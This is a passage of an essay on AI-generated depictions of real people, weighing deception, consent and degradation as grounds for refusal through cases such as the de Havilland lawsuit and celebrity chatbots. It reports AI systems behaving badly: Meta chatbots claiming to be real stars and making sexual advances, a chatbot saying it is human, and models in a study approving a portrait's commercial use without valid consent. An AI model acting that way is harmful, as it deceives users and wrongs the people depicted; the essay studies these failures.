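If the Schumer ad had carried an unmissable notice that the quotation was real but the footage was fake, viewers would have seen an artificial Schumer gloating over something he had actually said. Schumer might still have resented it, but a newspaper cartoonist could have drawn him grinning over the same quotation. Both the ad and the cartoon would be commentary on his conduct as a party leader, and would at most deny him esteem.

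Kirkpatrick would still object to the simulated performance, but the ad would then resemble the openly labelled imitation of a signature, which does not usurp anyone's authority. When a picture shows a politician's public conduct, most of the politician's personal complaint seems to depend on the deception.

As long as people are deceived, though, the politician has a complaint that voters don't share. Rini and Cohen's account of forced denials explains part of it. The Schumer ad used his real words, which made a denial especially awkward. Schumer couldn't truthfully say that he had never made the remark, only that he had made it in print and without the grin, which sounds like an evasion.

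The fake picture of the senator at the food bank makes her look good, so she has less to complain about. But if a journalist exposes it, voters may assume that her office made it, and she will then have to defend herself against accusations of a deception she had no part in.

Some political content also attacks who a politician is. The "diversity hire" line in the Harris video refers to her race and sex as well as her career. Viewers may hear it as contempt for Black women or as mockery of how her party chooses candidates. A company would have to decide which reading is right before refusing the video as degrading, and it has reason to hesitate because courts protect insulting satire. A sexual image of Harris doesn't raise this difficulty, because she has the same claim as anyone else to refuse being depicted that way.

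People who never sought office have a stronger complaint about political images than politicians do. Suppose a government press office alters a photograph of a protester's arrest so that she appears to be sobbing, then publishes it. This misleads the public about an official event and gives people a reason to distrust the office's genuine photographs. It also exposes the protester to ridicule while she is in the government's custody, and she may soon face a jury that has seen the picture. A caption admitting the alteration would remove most of the deception, but officials would still be using her arrest to humiliate her. An AI company therefore has good reason to refuse to add the tears, even if the government promises to label the picture.

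## Fiction, role-play and text about real people

Readers expect a novel to be mostly invented, so a novel about a real person can be false on every page without deceiving anyone about what it is. Curtis Sittenfeld's novel *Rodham* (2020) imagines Hillary Rodham's life if she had not married Bill Clinton. Fans also write stories, often romances, about real singers, actors and athletes, and share them free online. They call the genre real person fiction. Anna Todd's *After* began as fan fiction about Harry Styles of the band One Direction and later became a series of bestselling novels and films. Hardly any of these writers ask the people they depict for permission.

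Readers of a story labelled as fiction know that the author has made things up, but not which things. Suppose the singer in the labelled crime story kills her former manager, and the real manager did die in unexplained circumstances. Readers will know that the scene is invented, but some will suspect that the author has heard the real singer was involved in the death. That would be deceptive harm despite an honest label. The risk is much smaller if the victim is an invented character.

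Stories that nobody believes can still hurt the people in them. A singer may hate a romance about her and a married bandmate, particularly once fans start asking them both about it. She would object that she never agreed to the story or that it demeans her. American law gives her little help with either complaint.

### Why Olivia de Havilland lost

The film star Olivia de Havilland sued the television company FX on June 30, 2017, the day before her 101st birthday. FX had broadcast *Feud: Bette and Joan*, an eight-part drama about the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford, in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played de Havilland. FX had not asked de Havilland's permission. She objected to an invented interview at the 1978 Academy Awards and to a line in which her character calls her sister a "bitch". De Havilland herself had called her sister a "Dragon Lady".

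Some of Olivia de Havilland's claims concerned consent, because FX had used her name and identity without permission or payment. Her false light claim concerned scenes she considered untrue and insulting. The trial judge let the case go ahead, but the California Court of Appeal ended it in *De Havilland v. FX Networks, LLC* (2018).

On consent, the trial judge had reasoned that the drama added nothing new to de Havilland's likeness because FX wanted her to seem as real as possible. The appeal court replied that this would make the most accurate films the easiest to sue over. The First Amendment doesn't require producers to buy the rights to someone's story. They often do, but the court put this down to wanting the person's memories or a cheap way to avoid a lawsuit. This freedom also covers films about people who aren't stars. An army sergeant had sued the makers of *The Hurt Locker* for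 basing a character on him, and the court relied on the earlier ruling in their favour.

The false light claim failed for several reasons. Viewers of docudramas generally know that writers invent some scenes and conversations. The portrayal was overwhelmingly positive, and "bitch" meant much the same as "Dragon Lady". As a public figure, de Havilland also had to prove that FX knowingly or recklessly misled people about her. She argued that FX knew the interview had never happened, but the court said this wasn't enough, because all fiction is knowingly untrue. She had to show that FX intended viewers to take something defamatory as fact, or recklessly ignored the risk that they would.

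If de Havilland had won, dramatists would have had no safe way to portray a real person, because a realistic portrayal would have exposed them to a claim for using the person's identity and an imaginative one to a claim for false light. A consent rule would also have let anyone the series portrayed veto it. Crawford's grandson, whom *Feud* showed as a child without his permission, called it "a wonderful surprise", but FX would still have needed de Havilland's consent.

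The writer of the labelled crime story would probably win too, but the case would be closer. Most people would find it highly offensive to be shown as a murderer, so the outcome would depend on whether readers were likely to take the murder as fact. A writer who used the manager's real death to hint that the singer was guilty could lose.

The freedom that FX won has limits. The California Court of Appeal distinguished FX's case from an older one in which Clint Eastwood could sue a tabloid over a supposedly factual article about a love triangle, which he said was entirely false. Merchandise also gets less protection than drama. In 2001 California's highest court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. It asked whether a celebrity's likeness was raw material for an original work or the "very sum and substance" of the product. Tushnet (2018),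 in *Feud lawsuit foiled, but questions about transformativeness remain*, suggested that sketch artists and video game designers might wonder why they don't have the freedom the Court of Appeal gave authors and film-makers.

Viewers of *Feud* could see from Zeta-Jones's face that an actress was playing de Havilland. If FX had used AI to generate de Havilland's own face and voice, viewers would not have had that cue. The ruling is therefore a better guide for scripts written by a chatbot than for AI-generated video that reproduces a real person's face and voice.

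### The chatbot of Jennifer Ann Crecente

A role-play chatbot speaks as a person and makes up new lines for every user, whereas a novelist writes about the person. Jennifer Ann Crecente was in her last year of high school in Austin, Texas, when her ex-boyfriend murdered her in 2006. Eighteen years later, her father, Drew Crecente, received an automatic alert that her name had appeared on Character.AI, a service where users create chatbots for others to talk to.

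*An AI chatbot of a girl murdered in 2006 was created* (Business Insider, 2024) reports that somebody made a chatbot with the girl's name and yearbook photograph. Its profile described a friendly AI character with expertise in video game news, perhaps because her uncle Brian had founded a well-known gaming site. People used it in at least 69 chats. Her father asked the company hosting the chatbot to remove it and got an automated reply. Brian complained to his almost 31,000 followers on X, and an hour and a half later the company replied that it had removed the chatbot for breaking its impersonation rules.

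Impersonation was an odd reason to give. Vincent Conitzer, who works on AI ethics at Oxford, told Business Insider that this was "not quite impersonation" because the chatbot was openly an AI model. The profile did falsely describe Jennifer as a games journalist, which a stranger might have believed, but correcting that would not have satisfied her father.

Jennifer died long before anyone could have asked her to consent to the chatbot, and her family knew nothing about it. Her father also objected on his own behalf, because the alert made him relive her murder. In a letter quoted by the Daily Dot, he called commercial use of the character "patently offensive" and demanded that the company block any new version. His grief is a strong reason for the company to comply, even without evidence of what Jennifer would have wanted.

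It is harder to say whether the chatbot degraded her. The profile was friendly and didn't mock her. But somebody used a murdered girl's photograph to decorate a general-purpose chatbot, which seems disrespectful however polite its answers were. The question from the Three Stooges case helps explain why. A novel about Jennifer's murder might be painful for her family, but it could also offer insight into her life or into violence between teenagers. The chatbot's profile used her name and face for something unconnected with her, so there was little to weigh against her family's objection.

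A rule against impersonation would allow the same chatbot if it had a more prominent disclaimer and an accurate biography, so if Character.AI thought the family was right, it needed a rule about consent.

The company declared bankruptcy in October 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*), but people could still talk to its characters the following month. When asked whether it was human, an Oscar Wilde chatbot answered, "I am quite human, I assure you" (Phillips, *The Ticker Tape*). An informed user would know that Wilde, who died in 1900, was not replying, but might still wonder whether a living person was typing.

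### Meta's flirtatious celebrities

That reassurance doesn't apply when the celebrity is alive. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reported that dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used the names and likenesses of stars such as Swift, Scarlett Johansson and Selena Gomez. Users had made many of them with a Meta tool. A Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift, and people had interacted with that employee's chatbots more than 10 million times.

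During several weeks of tests, the chatbots often insisted they were the real stars, made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet them. When asked for intimate pictures, the adult characters produced photorealistic images of the stars in bathtubs or lingerie. Meta's spokesman said its tools should not have made such images, but that the characters were acceptable if Meta had labelled them as parodies. Meta deleted about a dozen of the chatbots, both labelled and unlabelled, shortly before the story appeared.

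Meta's defence of the characters dealt only with deception, and not very well. A user who sees "parody" on a profile and then reads repeated assurances that this is the real Taylor Swift has to decide which to believe, and while most people will decide correctly, some may not. Reuters had also reported that a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems died after a fall on his way to meet a different Meta chatbot, which had invited him to New York. It was a variant of a persona that Meta had created with the influencer Kendall Jenner. Jenner's part in the original persona could not protect a user who believed that a real person was waiting for him.

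None of the stars had given Meta permission. *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content Without Consent* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, puts this complaint first and treats the unauthorised use of the stars' likenesses as a violation of their rights. The law professor Mark Lemley doubted that the chatbots would qualify for the legal exception for entirely new work, because they just used the stars' images. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, which had also supported de Havilland in court, worried about obsessive fans who form an attachment to a chatbot and then look for the real person, which could happen even if Meta labelled every message.

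The chatbots also presented real women as sexually available to any stranger who wrote to them. "Parody" was a poor description of this, because inviting a user onto a tour bus for romance doesn't comment on Swift's music or behaviour. The invitations were degrading in themselves, and the pictures made the treatment worse.

### Why companies are more lenient with prose

Meta objected to its chatbots' intimate pictures but defended the characters that wrote the messages. Other rules also treat images and voices differently from text. OpenAI's clause on likenesses names photorealistic images and voices but not stories, and the Take It Down Act covers only visual depictions. Plausible reasons are that images and recordings are more realistic than prose, that people can more easily mistake them for evidence, and that a face or voice belongs to a person in a way that a description doesn't.

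The labelled crime story can help test these explanations. Suppose someone publishes it as an audiobook read by an AI copy of the singer's voice, with an opening announcement that the story is fiction and the voice is synthetic. The story could refer to the singer as "she", or it could use "I", so that she appears to narrate the murder herself.

| Reason for a stricter rule | Printed story | Cloned voice, "she" | Cloned voice, "I" |
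|---|---|---|---|
| It seems realistic | Only through its details | Yes | Yes |
| An extract could pass as evidence | Hardly | Only that she agreed to narrate | Yes, of a confession |
| It uses her face or voice | No | Yes | Yes |

Realism is the weakest of the three reasons. Listeners may remember a lifelike voice longer than a paragraph, which could matter even if they know the voice is synthetic. But a well-researched story that includes the singer's street, her dog and her favourite expressions might disturb her more than a clumsy copy of her voice. De Havilland's case also shows that counting realism alone against a work would make careful biographical drama more suspect than careless drama.

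A better reason is the risk that people will mistake a work for evidence. A genuine recording of someone's voice exists only if that person made those sounds, but anyone can type a sentence about a singer. If somebody cut the announcement and posted ten seconds of "I waited until he was asleep", listeners could take it for a confession. A paragraph copied from the printed story, by contrast, would look like fiction or gossip.

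This doesn't justify leniency towards all text. Invented emails, message screenshots and court papers also look like records, and a chatbot can write their contents in seconds. In the experiment with homemade political deepfakes, videos had no consistent advantage over text. A company worried about false evidence should therefore ask whether the content imitates a record, whatever the medium. Anthropic's instruction that Claude avoid persuasive writing with invented quotations from public figures is consistent with this approach, because a quotation is presented as a record of what someone said.

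Because a voice is tied to a person, the singer might object to a copy of her voice reading a bedtime story even when every listener hears the announcement, though she might not mind a stranger reading it. American courts upheld claims by the singers Bette Midler and Tom Waits over advertisements that imitated their voices, long before AI could clone voices. Those cases concerned advertising, so they don't settle what happens with a free audiobook, but they suggest that people regarded a distinctive voice as part of a person even when the imitator was human.

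On this view, the audiobook needs the singer's permission and the printed story doesn't. But tying consent to the use of her face or voice can't explain why the printed story's effect on her should matter less. A colleague has good reason to object to an explicit story about her, even if it uses neither her face nor her voice. A text-only chatbot can also speak as a real person. Even without pictures or recordings, Meta's Swift chatbots would have made advances in her name.

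Whether a system writes *about* someone or speaks *as* them therefore matters more than whether it produces text or images. A novelist can also use a real person as a first-person narrator, but readers get a finished book with the novelist's name on the cover. A chatbot user gets replies addressed to them personally, with no visible author, and may continue the conversation for weeks.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

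Any exemptions for fiction in usage policies apply to customers. The companies use other documents to describe how the models themselves should respond, and these mostly cover stories about real people through general principles.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, while staying faithful to what people intend. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, honesty and transparency, care, minimizing harm, and support for human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

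Some of these values are in tension when a user requests the labelled crime story. Faithfulness to the user's intent is a reason to write it. Care is a reason to consider the singer, who is affected but takes no part in the conversation. Honesty matters less because both the user and the model know that the story is invented, but honesty would matter more if the user asked for the story in the form of a news report.

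OpenAI's earlier explanation of the Spec adds that users can override the default of truthfulness, but only by explicit instruction. Asking for a short story seems explicit enough. The October 2025 version also warned of inaccurate, potentially damaging information about a person, but it listed this as one of the model's own mistakes, not as a limit on fiction.

The general values don't settle how cruel a story about the singer may be. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons. Such examples help little with hard cases. A useful pair would be a crime story with an invented victim and the same story about the singer's real manager, since only the second might revive a rumour.

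Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe the values and character the company wants the model to have, relies even more on judgment. Its honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it writes fiction or plays a role the user has set up. But Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A Taylor Swift chatbot that followed this rule could flirt in character, but it would have to break character if a user sincerely asked whether it was an AI. The rule would protect that user without giving Swift any say over the character.

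The constitution lists creative expression and privacy among many considerations for Claude to weigh, and doesn't rank them. This allows Claude to write an affectionate story about a famous singer and refuse a vicious one about a classmate. Anthropic's instructions for its own apps are much stricter and tell Claude to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures altogether.

A company might prefer a fixed rule even for a capable model because, as OpenAI notes, the model rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with the result. Claude can't tell whether a story about the singer is for a writing class or for a page that presents it as news. But a fixed rule also prevents Claude from helping with a novel like *Rodham*, where the author's purpose is clear from the request.

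## Which combination of grounds gives the right verdicts

A company that wants to protect people from both deception and unauthorised depiction could write either of two rules. A conjunctive rule, like OpenAI's clause on likenesses, forbids a depiction only if it lacks consent and could mislead. A disjunctive rule forbids a depiction with either fault. The conjunctive rule allows the labelled sexual image and a fake food-bank photograph that the senator has approved, while the disjunctive rule forbids both.

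### Five rules and eight cases

These five rules combine deception, consent and degradation in different ways:

1. **Deception rule:** refuse if the depiction could mislead people about a real person or event.
2. **Consent rule:** refuse if the person shown has not agreed to the depiction.
3. **Conjunctive rule:** refuse only if the depiction could mislead and the person has not agreed.
4. **Mixed rule:** refuse if the depiction could mislead, or if it is degrading and the person has not agreed.
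5. **Content-type rule:** refuse sexual content if the person has not agreed, and refuse anything else if it could mislead.

The disjunctive rule would give the same verdicts as the consent rule here, because nobody in the test cases agreed to anything.

| Case | Deception | Consent | Conjunctive | Mixed | Content-type | Probable majority view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sexual image | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
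| Private sexual image | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Humiliating cartoon of a head of government | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Depends on what counts as degrading | Allow | Allow |
| Flattering fake photograph | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse or label |
| Real words in a fake video | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Allow with a label |
| Labelled crime story about a living celebrity | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Depends on the telling | Allow | Usually allow |
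| Fake tirade | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Friend in costume | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Surveys support the last column for the sexual images. For the other cases it is an informed guess.

The deception rule and the conjunctive rule both allow the two sexual images, which is a serious failure. The rules give different verdicts only when the person depicted has agreed. Kirkpatrick mentions people with illnesses such as ALS, who can use an AI copy of their own voice after they can no longer speak. If one of them leaves a voicemail, the listener may wrongly believe that the person said the words aloud. The deception rule would block the message, but the conjunctive rule would allow it. Allowing it seems right, because the listener mainly wants to know whether the message came from that person, and it did. The senator's approval doesn't help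 her voters in the same way, because they want to know whether she went to the food bank.

The consent rule correctly blocks the sexual images, but it also blocks the cartoon of the prime minister, the crime story and the friend in a suit of armour. A company could allow the last of these by presuming consent wherever almost anyone would agree. That wouldn't work for the cartoon, because the prime minister would certainly refuse.

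Whether the mixed rule allows the cartoon depends on what "degrading" means. If any loss of esteem counts, the rule forbids most political satire. If only a denial of recognition respect counts, the rule allows the cartoon, which comments on how the prime minister governs, but still forbids the sexual images. It would usually allow the crime story too, unless the story were little more than an attack on the singer.

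The content-type rule comes closest to the majority view without requiring anyone to define degradation. Like the other four rules, it requires refusing the minister's video, even though the words are accurate and an honest notice would correct the false impression. Changing the video would be better, but a rule that offers only "allow" and "refuse" doesn't include that option.

### What a model can know when it receives a request

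A model receives the user's request, any uploaded pictures and the earlier conversation. The company can also check the finished picture. None of this shows who will see the picture, whether someone will crop out its label or whether a claim of consent is true.

A refusal based on deception therefore depends on predicting what the user will do with the image. The user who asks for the food-bank picture might post it as news, show it to a class studying fakes or delete it. Refusing to make a sexual image without consent requires no such prediction if, as Benn and Kirkpatrick argue, the wrong is complete once the image exists. The model still can't observe whether the person depicted agreed, but that is already settled when the request arrives. On Story and Jenkins's theory, the company would have to predict whether the user will share the sexual image.

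A company can reduce the guesswork about deception by asking whether the picture would pass for a record of a real event without its caption. A photorealistic image of the senator handing out groceries would pass, but one of her handing groceries to a dragon wouldn't. This test will sometimes block a teacher's harmless example, but the company can apply it without knowing what the user plans to do with the picture.

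A picture doesn't show whether its subject consented to it, so that information has to come from elsewhere. In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) tested whether five AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, use such information properly when they have it. The requests came from the marketing team of an invented company that wanted to use Ren's portrait in a conference programme or a skincare advertisement. Each request included a licence record. Some records showed that Ren had granted permission for the requested use. Others showed that Ren had refused, withdrawn permission or granted it only for the other use, or that no licence existed.

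When Ren instructed the systems to require valid permission for the stated purpose, they approved none of 540 requests that lacked it. Without that instruction, they wrote the skincare advertisement in 12 of 75 runs where permission was missing or invalid. None of those 12 runs involved a recorded refusal or withdrawal, but the systems complied in 5 of 15 runs where the marketing team only claimed that Ren had agreed verbally.

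Ren then restored the instruction and added a note about where the picture came from. When the note described an AI-generated picture and no licence existed, the systems approved 5 of 15 requests. They approved 8 of 15 when the note also named the company as the owner of the file's copyright, and none when the note described an ordinary photograph. In all 13 approvals, the systems reasoned that an AI-generated picture didn't show a real person, although the picture was a recognisable portrait of Ren.

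That reasoning wrongly assumes that a label settles the question of consent. A company can guard against this error by stating, as Ren recommends, that its likeness rules cover AI-generated pictures of identifiable people. The experiment used one person's face and only a few pictures, so it can't show how common the error is. The systems also accepted the licence records without verifying them. They could follow a consent rule when given the facts, but had no way to discover those facts themselves.

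*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that artists and other rights holders state in advance which uses they accept, and that software check each request against those conditions before generating anything. A singer could permit birthday messages in her voice but forbid advertisements. This would allow users more than a filter that blocks her name altogether.

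The proposal suits people with something to license, such as singers, better than it suits a schoolteacher, who is unlikely to register any conditions. But even a singer can't foresee every request. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people who let a company train AI on their data cannot meaningfully consent to all the outputs that might follow. A system of advance permission therefore needs narrow permissions that people can withdraw.

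A model also has to detect that a request concerns a real person. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) tested image generators with requests for celebrities, fictional characters and logos. Stability AI's models refused fewer than 2% of requests and Amazon's about 43%, but every model produced recognisable protected content. The three models that refused most often rejected about 80% of direct requests, two to five times their rate for indirect ones. A rule that depends on spotting names will miss many people whom users describe without naming.

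### The costs of refusing and complying

A company that can't be certain about a request has to decide which mistake would be worse. Let *p* be the chance that the requested picture would wrong someone, *H* the harm from wrongly making it and *R* the harm from wrongly refusing it. The expected harm from complying is *pH*, and the expected harm from refusing is (1 − *p*)*R*. Refusing is better when *p* is greater than *R* / (*R* + *H*).

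The ratios below are invented, but they show how the threshold moves.

| Request | Cost of wrongly complying, compared with wrongly refusing | Refuse if the chance of a wrong exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual image of a colleague | 50 times as high | 2% |
| Realistic, unlabelled picture of a senator | 4 times as high | 20% |
| Cartoon of a prime minister | Half as high | 67% |

Wrongly making a sexual image can seriously harm someone who had no part in the conversation, while wrongly refusing one deprives a consenting adult of one picture. Wrongly refusing a political cartoon disappoints the user and deprives the public of a piece of criticism. If the filter is stricter about some leaders than others, it also skews political debate.

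A company can therefore apply a consent rule to sexual images even if it can't verify consent. In the Grok conversations that Fontana and colleagues studied, users rarely presented themselves as the subject of a sexualised image. Some of the other subjects may have consented, but the chance that a given subject hadn't was almost certainly far above 2%. Refusing by default is reasonable, even though it will occasionally frustrate a performer who wants a picture of herself.

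Users can often get a refused picture from another tool, which reduces the benefit of refusing. This matters more when the ground for refusing is deception, because a fake photograph misleads voters just as much whichever company's software made it. But if making a sexual image of someone without their consent is itself wrong, a company has a reason not to make it even when a competitor will.

### Alternatives to refusal

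A company can often produce something close to what the user wanted. Whether that is acceptable depends on which ground made the original request a problem.

Labels address deception. The minister's video could carry a notice that the statement is real and the footage is AI-generated, inside the frame so that reposting doesn't remove it. The company should also add hidden marks. European Commission guidelines indicate that no single marking technique is likely to be enough, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary of recent European rules by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Even a good label on the fake tirade leaves the teacher exposed to viewers who miss or discount it. Labels don't address the wrong done by the private sexual image, because that wrong doesn't depend on deceiving anyone.

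Making a picture less realistic also prevents deception, and an unrealistic style is harder to crop out than a caption. OpenAI already produces cartoons for some election scenes. A drawing of the senator at a food bank could still illustrate an article about hunger, but it would not serve a campaign that wants voters to think she was there, so the substitution mostly frustrates the users whom the company wants to stop. It doesn't solve the problem of sexual images, because an explicit cartoon of a colleague still uses her as sexual material.

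Removal on complaint works for pictures that most people wouldn't mind. If the friend in armour dislikes the picture, they can ask the group chat to delete it, and little harm has been done. The colleague in the private sexual image can't complain because she doesn't know it exists. A complaint about the tirade may arrive after the school has suspended the teacher, and by then the company can't recall downloaded copies.

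Another option is to record who made each picture. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, argue that American courts should treat a generator as a defectively designed product if it lets people make anonymous, untraceable sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. They recommend watermarks that identify the user who made the image, and generators that make sexual images only from text, not from photographs. Under their proposal, a company that added reasonable safeguards would escape liability even if a determined user got past them.

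They describe such measures as friction, meaning small obstacles that deter people without making an act impossible, and expect friction to stop the many users who make these images casually. That is plausible, since hundreds of the Grok users in Fontana and colleagues' sample made only one such request. But banning uploads protects an unknown colleague better than a film star, whose face a generator may already be able to produce from her name. Traceability gives a victim someone to sue, but only after someone has wronged her. It should accompany refusal for sexual images and could replace refusal for some less serious requests. Traceability may also discourage creative work, so Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest limiting it to pictures of real people.

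### Is a rule by content type ad hoc?

One could object that the content-type rule merely reflects popular reactions, forbidding sexual deepfakes because people dislike them and permitting cartoons because people like them. If the rule has no deeper reason behind it, no one can use it to decide a new case.

Two recent legal frameworks make a similar distinction. Since August 2, 2026, European law has required people who use AI to make deepfakes to label them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Labels are not enough for intimate images, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban on nudification tools, which it justifies by victims' dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life. The ban covers tools intended to make such images. It also covers general-purpose generators if users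 can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the images with them and the company lacks adequate safeguards. A company that sells a tool intended for intimate images of real people must provide a reliable way to collect and demonstrate those people's consent.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues also want stricter duties for sexual output than for harmless output. They treat political deepfakes separately because American law strongly protects political speech and courts may not find an identifiable victim to whom the company owes a duty. Those are good reasons for courts to hesitate over lawsuits, but they don't show that misleading voters is a lesser wrong. A company can refuse to generate the food-bank photograph even if nobody could sue over it.

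These frameworks may agree only because they reflect shared intuitions. Kugler and Pace's survey provides better evidence. It found that labelling a deepfake as fictional made it seem less wrong only if it was not pornographic. We would expect this if people object to most fakes mainly because they deceive, and to sexual ones for another reason. As the comparison with donating a kidney suggested, that reason is the importance of control over one's sexual life.

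The objection that the content-type rule is ad hoc still has some force, because the rule handles several other cases badly. It permits pupils to pass round an AI-made drawing of their teacher as a wailing baby, since the drawing is neither sexual nor misleading. It permits a clearly labelled picture that removes a Muslim woman's headscarf. It also permits a performer to sell AI-generated sexual images of herself to subscribers who believe they are buying photographs, because she has consented and the rule ignores deception in sexual content.

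The rule can easily be fixed for the performer's case by testing all content for deception and also requiring consent for sexual content. The other two cases show that sexual content is a stand-in for a broader category. The mixed rule describes that category more accurately when "degrading" means denying someone recognition respect. The headscarf picture overrides a woman's decision about her own body, much as a fake nude does. The drawing of the teacher, unlike the one of the prime minister, comments on nothing of public concern and serves only to torment someone.

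The mixed rule is therefore the better principle, but the content-type rule is easier to apply. A filter can detect explicit images far more reliably than disrespect, and reviewers judging disrespect may be harder on jokes they dislike. A company can reasonably use the content-type rule for most requests, check for deception throughout, and add a narrow ban on humiliating private people or exposing them in ways they would probably reject.

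The company should also define sexual content more broadly than the European ban does. The ban doesn't cover pictures of partly nude people that don't expose intimate parts or show explicit sexual activity, so it would miss many of the edits that Grok users requested.

### One ground or several

A single ground would be easy for users to understand and would leave reviewers less room to follow their own tastes. The best candidate is authority over one's own image. Kirkpatrick argues that violating that authority is the primary wrong, and that distress and lost reputation are secondary wrongs that follow from it. The theory also explains what is wrong with hidden cameras and leaked private photographs, which involve no AI. On this view, a company wouldn't need a separate rule for each kind of damage.

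Some critics think consent is the wrong idea even for sexual deepfakes. *From Consent to Control* (2025), a law-journal note, argues that yes-or-no consent fits them poorly because the maker doesn't need the victim to take part in anything, and proposes a "post-consent" framework instead. But people can decide how others use their image without helping to produce it, and the fact that a maker can easily ignore their decision is no reason to stop asking for their consent.

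The approved food-bank photograph is a more serious problem for Kirkpatrick's theory. If the senator agrees to it, nobody has violated her authority over her image, yet her voters are still misled. Deception also fails as a single ground. A rule based only on deception would protect the voters but not the colleague in the private sexual image, because nobody lied to or about the colleague.

A single deeper principle, such as Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, may well explain why deception and non-consensual sexual images are both wrong. Someone who deceives voters uses them to win an election, and someone who makes a sexual image of a colleague uses her for pleasure. But a company applying this principle would still need to ask both whether viewers will be misled and whether the person shown has been used in a way that required their agreement.

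Deception and consent are separate grounds because they concern different people. A senator can give up her own complaint about a fake photograph, but not her voters' complaint that it misleads them. Viewers who know a sexual image is fake aren't deceived, but that doesn't mean the woman it depicts consented.
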